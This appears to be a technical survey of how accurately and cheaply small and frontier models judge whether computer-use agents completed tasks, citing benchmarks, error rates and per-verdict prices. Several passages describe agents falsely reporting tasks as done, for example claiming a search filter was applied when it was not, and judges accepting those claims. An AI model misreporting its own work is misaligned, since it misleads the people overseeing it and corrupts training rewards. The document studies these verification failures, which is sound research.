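# Small versus frontier models as verifiers of AI agents: accuracy, cost and latency

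## What a verifier does for an agent and how its errors are counted

A verifier is a model that reads the record of an AI agent's work on a task and decides whether the agent completed it. Developers need very large numbers of these decisions to train agents and to choose among an agent's attempts. They usually use frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, which are expensive at that volume. Researchers have therefore tried using small verifiers (usually under about 40 billion parameters) and the cheap tiers of commercial services. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often the cheaper model accepts failed attempts and how often it rejects successful ones.

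### From instruction to verdict

The agents considered here operate computers. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that look at the screen and simulate mouse and keyboard input, much as a person would. Suppose a user asks such an agent to change the travel figure in the budget spreadsheet to 4,200 and save the file. The agent receives a screenshot, writes a line or two of reasoning and issues an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The computer carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. After a few rounds, the agent has clicked the right cell, typed the number, pressed Enter and reported that the task is complete. But it never pressed Save, so the file on disk still holds the old figure even though the last screenshot shows 4,200 in the right place.

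The full record of this attempt is called a trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the screen or page, each r is a piece of reasoning and each a is an action. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function of the goal and the trajectory. In the simplest case, its output is 0 or 1. Many researchers say "judge" instead of "verifier"; the two words mean the same here.

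The budget run is a false success, meaning that it failed but looks finished and the agent declared it finished. Such runs are hard to verify. The rules of evidence in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguish what the screen displays, which a screenshot can show, from what the program saved, which can only be checked in the file. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) states this limit formally. If the deciding fact is off-screen, then among runs with the same visible screen the screenshot carries no information about the outcome, and any judge that sees only that image must accept failed runs as often as successful ones. A larger model does not help with this. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a real case on a Linux desktop in which an agent claimed to have switched on "Do Not Disturb". The screenshots were not decisive, and the verifier confirmed the failure only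 after opening the settings and running several system commands.

The verdict also depends on what counts as success. Under the judge's prompt in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a missing save counts as a failure only if the task asked for one. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface elements, is stricter on some tasks and gives no credit until the agent has pressed Apply, Save or OK. If the user had asked only for the new figure, the same trajectory could pass under the first rule and fail under the second, with neither judge making a mistake.

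### What the verdict is for

An outcome verdict is a single success-or-failure decision on the whole trajectory. A judge can also give step scores, one for each action. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the judge marks each step as reaching the goal, making progress or contributing nothing. Step scores show where a run went wrong, but they cost more because the judge answers once per step instead of once per trajectory. Their errors also accumulate. Abrich calculates that a step-by-step critic that wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions, with independent errors, has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of blocking at least one sound action in a 25-step run. The process score of Rosset and colleagues falls between an outcome verdict and step scores. It awards points for sub-goals and does not penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control.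 An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can earn full process credit, even though the outcome verdict is failure because the user still has no product.

The first major use of verdicts is in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For agents that use computers, the reward is typically 1 on completion and 0 at every earlier step, and Hu and colleagues say a run usually takes 50 to 200 steps. The algorithm therefore has to adjust dozens of separate choices using one final number, and if a verifier supplies that number, a wrong verdict misdirects the training of all of them. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *OSReward* that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at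 each task, takes 51,200 verdicts.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed examples to reproduce a given output for a given input. A verifier can filter an agent's own attempts, deciding which are good enough to become examples. Pan and colleagues tried this on iPhone tasks, with each step scored by a judge made of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Before fine-tuning, the agent completed 8 of 52 test tasks. It completed 11 after fine-tuning on all of its attempts, and 14 after fine-tuning only on the steps that the judge approved. The numbers are small, but they suggest that even an imperfect filter helps.

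Small verifiers are often made by distillation, which means training a model on examples from a stronger one. Sun and colleagues made the two judges released with *OSReward* by fine-tuning small models on the written reasoning of strong judges and then applying reinforcement learning.

Verdicts are also useful at test time, when the agent is working and its parameters are fixed. In best-of-n selection, the agent attempts one task n times and the system keeps the attempt that the verifier ranks highest. The agent can also retry after a rejection. Pan and colleagues let a web agent reflect and try again up to three times whenever the judge rejected its work. The relative gain in the agent's success rate was 29% with a frontier judge and 16% with the open-weight one.

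Their preliminary analysis found that wrong rejections did more harm in this set-up than wrong acceptances. An agent that has to start again after succeeding nearly always fails the second time, while a wrong acceptance only means that a failed attempt is not retried. In training, wrong acceptances tend to do more harm, because each one rewards the behaviour that led to the failure. No single error rate can therefore rank verifiers for every purpose.

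### Why not write a program instead

A short program can often check a computer task, and benchmark builders long preferred this method. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it for 369 desktop tasks. When the agent stops, one function fetches the evidence from the virtual machine, such as the finished spreadsheet, and another compares it with the expected result. On the budget task, such a program would open the file, read the cell and find the old figure at once. Some errors are almost impossible to see any other way. *OpenComputer* (2026) shows a sheet in which the agent typed one long entry into a single cell instead of filling two neighbouring ones. The sheet looks nearly right in the picture, but the mistake is clear in the workbook file. Programs are also cheap to run and, unlike model judges, return the same score every time. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues,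 2026) gave its production judge three identical copies of one piece of work and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Somebody has to write the program, however. The *OSWorld* tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions. Writing and examining the check for one task took about two hours, and the whole benchmark took roughly 1,800 hours of work by nine computer science students. That is feasible for a few hundred tasks but impractical for the tens of thousands that training can use. *OSReward* points out that a program also needs a live machine to inspect, so it cannot check stored trajectories whose environment is gone. Many real requests also have no result that a program could test.

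Rigid checks also reject good work. Lù and colleagues compared the official checking programs of five web benchmarks with expert verdicts and found that the programs accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails because the program accepts only the park's name. Such errors can change rankings. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, the programs gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than one built on GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), while the experts gave the GPT-4o agent the higher rate (42.3% against 33.3%).

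Having a model write the checking programs saves labour, but it is still difficult to get programs that penalise serious errors properly. Shi and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, generated 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then corrupted the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the programs failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 deducted only 0.4% to 10.7%. Most tasks have no carefully written and tested program, but where one exists and the machine is still available to inspect, there is little reason to pay a model for the verdict.

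Researchers began asking general models for these verdicts in early 2024. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model and a frontier model at the time, the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot, and prompted it to reason before deciding. It agreed with the benchmark's own checks on 80.6% of WebArena runs and with human judges on 90.6% of Android runs. The same study tested a cheaper substitute, in which a small open-weight vision model, fine-tuned to describe screenshots, passed its descriptions to the open-weight text model Mixtral. This pair agreed on 74.4% and 92.9% of runs respectively, while the small vision model alone agreed on 68.0% and 70.2%. Around the same time, the WebVoyager project used GPT-4V in a similar role, showing it the run's screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge followed in 2025 with a longer procedure that extracts the key requirements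 from the task, scores each screenshot for relevance and judges from the most relevant few. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues described the prompted vision model as close to standard practice by mid-2026.

### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a verifier by running it on trajectories whose outcomes they already know. People usually have to label those outcomes, which takes a lot of time. For *OSReward*, three annotators labelled each trajectory independently and two senior reviewers settled disagreements; labelling 1,019 trajectories took about 800 hours. Experts also disagree on some outcomes. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label part of their collection, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, so small differences between verifiers near that level may reflect the labels as much as the models.

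Every verdict falls into one of four groups: an accepted success, a rejected success, a rejected failure or an accepted failure. The usual measures are ratios of the counts in these groups. The table gives these measures for two invented verifiers, A and B, which judge the same 1,000 trajectories (200 successes and 800 failures).

| Measure | How to calculate it | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
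| Success recall | accepted successes ÷ all successes | 99% | 90% |
| Failure recall | rejected failures ÷ all failures | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | accepted failures ÷ all failures | 40% | 10% |
| Precision | accepted successes ÷ all acceptances | 38% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of success recall and failure recall | 79.5% | 90% |
| Plain accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 67.8% | 90% |

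Verifier A is lenient. It accepts 198 of the 200 successes and 320 of the 800 failures (40%), so only 38% of its 518 acceptances are right. Verifier B accepts 180 successes and 80 failures, so 69% of its 260 acceptances are right. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on the runs that A accepts is training mostly on failures, even though A rarely misses a success.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of any of this. A verifier that rejected all 1,000 trajectories without reading them would score 80%, well above A. The same problem occurs with real data in the hard portion of *OSReward*, where 70% of trajectories are failures. Rejecting everything there would score 70%, and the best of 27 judges scored 69.7%. Balanced accuracy distinguishes that judge from a verifier that always gives the same answer, since the judge's balanced accuracy was also 69.7% and the verifier's would be 50%.

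Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake a verifier can make. B's 100 errors consist of 80 accepted failures and 20 rejected successes. A stricter verifier with 20 accepted failures and 80 rejected successes would have the same 90% accuracy, but 86% of its acceptances would be right, compared with 69% for B. Balanced accuracy has the same problem. If A's two rates were swapped, so that it accepted 60% of successes and rejected 99% of failures, its balanced accuracy would stay at 79.5% while its precision rose from 38% to 94%. Reporting recall on both successes and failures is safest, as the WebVoyager judge shows. It matched human verdicts on about 85% of cases in an early test, but Rosset and colleagues later measured a false positive rate of at least 45% for it on other trajectories.

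Precision has a further peculiarity, which is that it depends on the agent as well as the verifier. If p is the share of trajectories that succeed, s the success recall and f the failure recall, then

precision = p·s ÷ (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

As p falls, a verifier accepts fewer successes and more failures, so its precision drops even though the verifier has not changed. If half of the trajectories were successful, A's precision would be 71% and B's 90%. If one in twenty were successful, A's would be 12% and B's 32%.

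The same effect appears in measured data. Sun and colleagues, testing *VeriCUA*, ran a single-call judge (one that reads a fixed selection of evidence and answers in one model call) on agents in two desktop environments, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. The judge's false positive rate was similar in both, at 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, but its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The published rates imply that about 44% of the OSWorld runs had succeeded, compared with only about 24% of the ScienceBoard runs. The judge also recognised fewer of the successes on ScienceBoard (60% against 75%), but this explains the smaller part of the gap, since precision would still have fallen to about 48% if it had recognised 75% in both.

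This most affects agents that are early in training or working on difficult tasks, since they seldom succeed. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because false acceptances contaminate fine-tuning data and add noise to rewards. When few attempts succeed, a verifier must reject nearly all failures to keep precision high. For example, if 20% of attempts succeed and the verifier accepts 90% of those, it must reject 97.5% of failures to reach 90% precision.

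## How accurately small and frontier models judge the same trajectories

Few models come close to rejecting 97.5% of failures. *OSReward* compares 27 judges on the same trajectories. The strictest, GPT-5.2, rejected 92.2% of the failures but also 27% of the successes. The better cheap models come within about four percentage points of the best frontier models in overall accuracy. Nearly all of that difference comes from a minority of hard-to-judge runs, mostly failures that look like successes, and frontier models are not reliable on those runs either.

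### The first comparison, on web tasks

Lù and colleagues built *AgentRewardBench* in 2025 to test whether a general model could replace an expert as a judge of agent trajectories. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents attempting 351 tasks in five web benchmarks. Some tasks involved shopping or posting on copies of ordinary websites, and others involved the business software that IT departments use. The agents ran on four models, two commercial and two open-weight. Experts labelled every trajectory for success, unwanted side effects and repeated actions.

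The 12 judges included GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini, which were given the same prompt. Each judge read a record of the run and the final page, shown as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's contents). With the tree, GPT-4o had a precision of 69.8% and a success recall of 83.1%, compared with 61.5% and 86.1% for GPT-4o mini. With the screenshot, the two were closer, at 68.1% and 80.3% for GPT-4o and 64.5% and 78.3% for GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini judged a run successful, it was therefore wrong 35.5% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 30.2% to 31.9% for GPT-4o.

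The difference was real, but neither model was good enough. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The GPT-4o judge also wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent (52.6%) above the GPT-4o agent (50.0%) on WebArena, as did the benchmark's checking programs.

### Twenty-seven judges under one prompt

*OSReward*, published in July 2026, covers newer models and more platforms. Sun and colleagues wrote new tasks for live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and had agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempt them. Some runs lasted 100 steps. The final set has 1,019 trajectories, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. An answer that the agent had not found or checked on the computer counted as a failure even if it was correct.

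Each of the 27 judges received the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, and the last five screenshots, and answered in one call without tools. None was trained specifically for the task. The prompt, which was the same for all of them, included the labelling rule and a warning that the agent might wrongly claim success in its history. The table shows five of these judges and the untuned Qwen3.5-9B, which Sun and colleagues measured separately because they later trained a judge from it.

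| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.1% | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% |

At this sample size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the first two judges are effectively tied. Their lead over the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

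Accuracy did not rise consistently with model size. Qwen3-VL-235B has about 26 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but scored lower. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model (77.1%) beat both the 30-billion (69.4%) and 235-billion models. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, the largest model, with 397 billion parameters, scored highest (85.8%), but the 27-billion model (82.0%) beat the 122-billion one (79.6%). A model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of its family, scored 82.3%, slightly above GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's flagship when Lù and colleagues ran their test.

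Tests on phones gave similar results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 931 human-labelled Android trajectories. With a plain prompt and up to 48 screenshots from each run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.9% and GPT-5-mini 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a higher commercial tier, scored 86.0%. A higher tier therefore doesn't guarantee better verdicts, but the test included no Opus-class model, so it doesn't show how these models compare with the very best judges.

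When choosing a judge, a model's recall on successes and on failures matters more than its accuracy ranking. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar accuracy on *OSReward* but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5-mini lets through 20% of failures, while Haiku lets through 13% but rejects 19% of successes. About 86% of the *OSReward* runs that Opus 4.8 accepts are actual successes, compared with 83% for Haiku, 78% for GPT-5-mini and 65% for Qwen3.5-9B. If the recalls stayed the same but the agent succeeded only one time in five, those figures would fall to 67%, 61%, 54% and 38%. Haiku would then be a better filter for training data than GPT-5-mini, despite being cheaper and less accurate overall.

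### The hard cases

Sun and colleagues also set aside 284 hard trajectories, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates and returned 89 to the ordinary set, either because the disagreement had not reflected real difficulty or to keep the intended mix. Many of the remaining runs are false successes, and others are real successes that the agent reached by a confusing route.

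The next table shows the same six models' results on these runs. The last column gives their accuracy on the other 735 trajectories, calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy, hard | Success recall, hard | Failure recall, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard | Accuracy, other 735 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 98% |
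| GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 79.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% | 50.1% | 90% |

As the last column shows, the gap looks small on the full set because nearly three-quarters of the trajectories are easy enough that GPT-5-mini judges them as well as Opus 4.8 does. Opus 4.8's entire 3.6-point lead comes from the hard runs, where it is 13.4 points ahead. The gap a developer sees will therefore depend on how often their agent produces hard runs. An agent that usually fails in obvious ways, by looping or stopping early, is easier to judge than one that nearly finishes and then claims success.

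Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy here, because always answering "fail" would match Opus 4.8's plain accuracy on this set and beat the 27 judges' mean of 52%. The balanced accuracy scores show that Opus 4.8 can distinguish good runs from bad ones, whereas Qwen3-VL-235B barely can.

Balanced accuracy also narrows the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5-mini from 13.4 points to 6.9. Plain accuracy penalises a lenient judge heavily when most runs are failures, so some large differences in *OSReward*'s hard-set accuracy are partly differences in strictness. Qwen3.5-397B, for instance, has an accuracy of 58.5% but a balanced accuracy of 67.9%, level with GPT-5.5. GPT-5 falls to a balanced accuracy of 53.8%, below GPT-5-mini. The hard set has fewer than 90 successes, so differences of a few points in this column may be chance.

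A judge can have good balanced accuracy and still accept too many failures to be safe for training. Qwen3.5-397B gets its score by accepting 92% of the hard successes but also 56% of the hard failures. Even when Opus 4.8 accepts a trajectory from this set, it is right only about half the time. GPT-5-mini is right 39% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-235B is right 30% of the time, the same rate a judge would get by accepting everything.

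### Why judges accept failed runs

Most of the 27 judges wrongly accept runs more often than they wrongly reject them. Together they made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and even the strongest made about two. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of tasks the agent had left incomplete, and this was the most common error for every judge, including the strict ones. In one such run, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account reads as if the work were finished. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, although the formula returned zero from source data that was visibly not zero.

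Sun and colleagues reran 12 of the judges with one part of the input changed to look for the cause. Removing all of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The drop in accuracy was several times larger on web tasks, where the text the agent typed often shows what it was trying to do. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

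The number and choice of screenshots had little effect on accuracy. Replacing the last five with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of final screenshots rose from one to 16.

Their explanation is that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screen, so a confident claim of success at the end of a failed run misleads them. Errors in *AgentRewardBench* are consistent with this. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and judged the run successful. GPT-4o mini's precision was also almost as high with no view of the final page (60.7%) as with a screenshot (64.5%).

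The ablations show that judges use the text and that it usually helps them, but they do not prove that false claims cause the leniency. Testing this would require removing or reversing only those claims and counting how many more failures the judges caught. On the hard set, judges also had more trouble with failures in which the agent had misread the screen or clicked the wrong thing than with planning failures. This could be because bad plans are visible in the text, or because small visual details are difficult for these models.

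Screenshots mattered more in the phone study, probably in large part because its plain judge did not receive the agent's reasoning by default. Wang and colleagues found that using 48 screenshots instead of only the final one added 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. With three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 87.3%. Adding the agent's reasoning and lists of the elements on each screen raised it to 90.1%, close to the 90.8% it reached with 48 screenshots and without that text, so for this model text could largely replace the extra screenshots. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained almost nothing from the added text (84.0% to 84.3%).

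The phone study also shows that leniency varies between models. Wang and colleagues examined the trajectories that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, 30 of these 48 errors were successful trajectories judged as failures, often because the judge focused on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failed trajectories judged as successes, typically because the judge overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or counted a partly completed task as complete.

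### Repeated verdicts and majority votes

When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same inputs with some randomness in its choice of words, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed, though its overall accuracy stayed about the same. Changing the screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, which is no more than rerunning the judge did.

Stable accuracy is enough to estimate an agent's success rate, because the changes cancel out. In a training run with 51,200 verdicts, however, a flip rate of 6% to 9% means about 3,000 to 4,600 rewards would have been different if the judge had answered again.

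Longer reasoning helps weak judges most. Turning on Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, while a higher reasoning setting added only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at its highest setting.

In *OSReward*, a vote among the top three judges was only about one point better than the best single judge. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But the judges' mistakes are not independent, because they all misjudge the same deceptive runs. Choosing judges from different companies does not help much either. Judges from different model families agreed almost as much as judges from the same family, averaging 0.71 and 0.73 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

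Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of trajectories. This is a weak result for a yes-or-no question, because a pool with one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would reach 100% without giving any way to tell which judge is right.

Voting is more useful for making a judge stricter. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with six judging methods on the phone trajectories. Accepting a run when at least three methods approved it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% success recall. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. A developer with plenty of attempts to choose from might accept that tradeoff, since losing a third of the successes may do less harm than training on more failures.

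### Longer trajectories

Judges do worse on long runs, though the effect of length is hard to isolate. Sun and colleagues tested eight judges on OSWorld's desktop tasks, using the benchmark's checking programs as the reference. Accuracy was 76% on runs of up to 16 steps and 57% on longer ones, while wrong acceptances rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute the drop to the judges' view of the run, since a judge cannot confirm from the final five screenshots what happened 40 steps earlier. But failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, at least in *OSReward*, so a lenient judge would be less accurate on long runs even if length itself made no difference. The checking programs also reject some good work, and a judge that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong.

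*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on text-only agents, without screenshots. The judges compared two trajectories of an agent using software tools and chose the better one, so guessing would score 50%. A panel of models supplied the correct answers, and people checked a sample. Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs under 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Few pairs could have been that long, however, because even the longest category averaged about 6,500 tokens per trajectory.

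The effect of trajectory length looks less severe when length is measured in conversation turns instead of tokens. General models used as judges scored 60.2% on trajectories of one to five turns, 71.8% on those of 16 to 20, and 65.8% on those of 31 or more. Reward models, which output only a numerical score, fell to 52.0% in the longest group. Short trajectories can evidently be hard to judge too, and the amount of text may matter more than the number of turns.

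Model size again did not predict performance well in this test. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 67.4%, close to GPT-5's 68.5%. GPT-5 was far better at judging whether an agent had properly refused an unsafe request (84.8% against 57.4%), but Qwen3-4B was better on the hardest multi-turn plans (60.2% against 45.8%).

Computer-use runs of more than 100 steps are the hardest test so far. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record desktop tasks with a median length of 121 steps. The annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded a run for each. Swapping the two recordings produced failures that look competent throughout but carry out the wrong instruction. In one, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file.

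The table gives results for single-call judges on the 528 harder items, which the researchers selected because three open-weight models often misjudged them.

| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
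| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% |

A 27-billion-parameter model equals Gemini 3.1 Pro on balanced accuracy, and a 9-billion-parameter model is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the Qwen and Gemini judges received screenshots merged in groups of four and the GPT judges did not. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could search the recording with tools, reaching the study's best result of 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools.

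The small models were still more lenient. Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 38% of the failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15%, so about 65% of Qwen's acceptances were right, compared with 78% of Gemini's. Misleading claims by the agent cannot fully explain this leniency, because Qwen 3.5 9B accepted half of the failures even though these recordings contain only screenshots and actions, with no agent reasoning or closing claim of success. Small models seem to accept a failed run if it looks orderly and complete.

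Some judges cannot read such long runs in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes an attempt to have models judge every step of a desktop trajectory in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models completed the task. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors because the request was too large, held too many images or exceeded the model's context window. Shrinking or merging the images avoids some of these limits but removes detail that the verdict may depend on.

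### Results for newer frontier models

The newest judges in *OSReward* date from spring 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) includes GPT-5.6 as a judge and reuses 292 web trajectories from *AgentRewardBench*, 32% of which were successful. It measures the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 0.5. The reported differences imply about 0.93 for a Claude Opus model, 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.87 for the smaller Claude Haiku.

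The frontier models still lead by about five points on these web tasks, though the newer generation has not made the cheaper models useless. But this measure does not depend on the score a judge requires before it accepts a run, so two judges could have the same result while one accepted far more failures than the other. Unwanted side effects also remain hard to detect. The decision models in the same test, which return a probability without writing an explanation, scored between 6.5% and 35.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall for side effects.

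## What a verdict costs in money and time

The last few points of accuracy are expensive. On the *OSReward* trajectories, a verdict cost between 4 and 9 cents from the two best frontier judges and about a fifth of a cent from the better cheap models. The difference is trivial over a few hundred verdicts, but a training run needs tens of thousands. It also matters more when the agent's attempts are cheap. A five-cent verdict adds little to the cost of a one-dollar attempt, but it more than doubles the cost of a three-cent attempt.

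### From tokens to a price per verdict

Providers charge by the token, with one price for what the model reads and a higher one, often about five times as high, for what it writes. For a single-call judge,

cost per verdict = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Input usually accounts for most of the cost of a verdict, because a judge reads a long record and gives a short answer. When Sun and colleagues trained small judges with reinforcement learning, they allowed up to 24,576 tokens for the prompt and 512 for the response. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to the cloud-cost company Finout (2026). At those prices, a request of the maximum size would cost 13.6 cents, including 12.3 cents for input. Output accounts for a larger share if the judge reasons at length before answering.

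Screenshots can make up most of the input. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the requests of CUAJudge, an earlier judge that reads many screenshots at once, and estimated that a run with 52 images takes about 80,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 per image including the accompanying text. Reading those tokens once at $5 per million would cost 40 cents. The *OSReward* judges receive only the last five screenshots, so the image cost stays about the same however long the run is, but the text of the agent's reasoning and actions still grows with each step.

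The table is based on Sun and colleagues' prices for judging all 1,019 trajectories once. Dividing by 1,019 gives the price per verdict, and multiplying that by 51,200 gives the price of their example training run. OS-Shepherd-9B is the smaller of the two judges they trained and released.

| Judge | All 1,019 trajectories | One verdict | 51,200 verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 8.4¢ | $4,320 | 89.7% |
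| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 4.5¢ | $2,280 | 89.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $20.37 | 2.0¢ | $1,020 | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $7.96 | 0.78¢ | $400 | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $6.20 | 0.61¢ | $310 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 0.21¢ | $109 | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 0.20¢ | $101 | 87.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 0.13¢ | $68 | 86.1% |

An Opus 4.8 verdict cost nearly twice as much as a GPT-5.5 verdict, even though input tokens cost $5 per million with both models and output tokens cost more with GPT-5.5. The same trajectory must have produced more billable tokens with Opus. Providers convert text and images into tokens differently, and models write answers of different lengths, so a developer comparing judges should measure the cost on a sample of real trajectories instead of relying on list prices alone.

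The OS-Shepherd price is an estimate based on what hosting companies charged for models of similar size in May 2026. It may be too high. Wan and colleagues use a hosted rate of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for a 9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a request of the maximum size above would cost 0.11 cents.

### The bill for a training run

Sun and colleagues put the cost of their 51,200-verdict example run at about $4,000 with Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Their claim that the small judge is 30 to 60 times cheaper follows from these totals, which make it about 34 times cheaper than GPT-5.5 and 59 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

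The paper gives two prices for judging the full set with Opus. The itemised price is $86.04, which makes the run $4,320. The other is about $100, or 9.8 cents per verdict, which would make the run about $5,000. The itemised price is closer to the paper's own total for the run. The conclusion is the same with either price, but the saving would be 74 times with the $100 figure instead of 59.

Most of the saving is available without training a special judge. GPT-5-mini has the same overall accuracy as OS-Shepherd-9B and would judge the whole run for $109, about 40 times less than Opus 4.8. Switching to OS-Shepherd-9B saves only another $41. The better reason to switch is its strictness on the hard trajectories, where it rejects 57.6% of failures compared with 46.5% for GPT-5-mini.

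A vote among three judges triples the number of verdicts. Scoring every step of 50-step trajectories would turn 51,200 calls into 2.56 million, which would cost about $114,000 at GPT-5.5's average price per verdict. This estimate is rough because step-scoring requests may be shorter than outcome requests, but it explains why developers seldom use frontier models to score steps at this scale.

Prices also change quickly, especially for cheap models. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI now lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, and its flagship GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 4.8.

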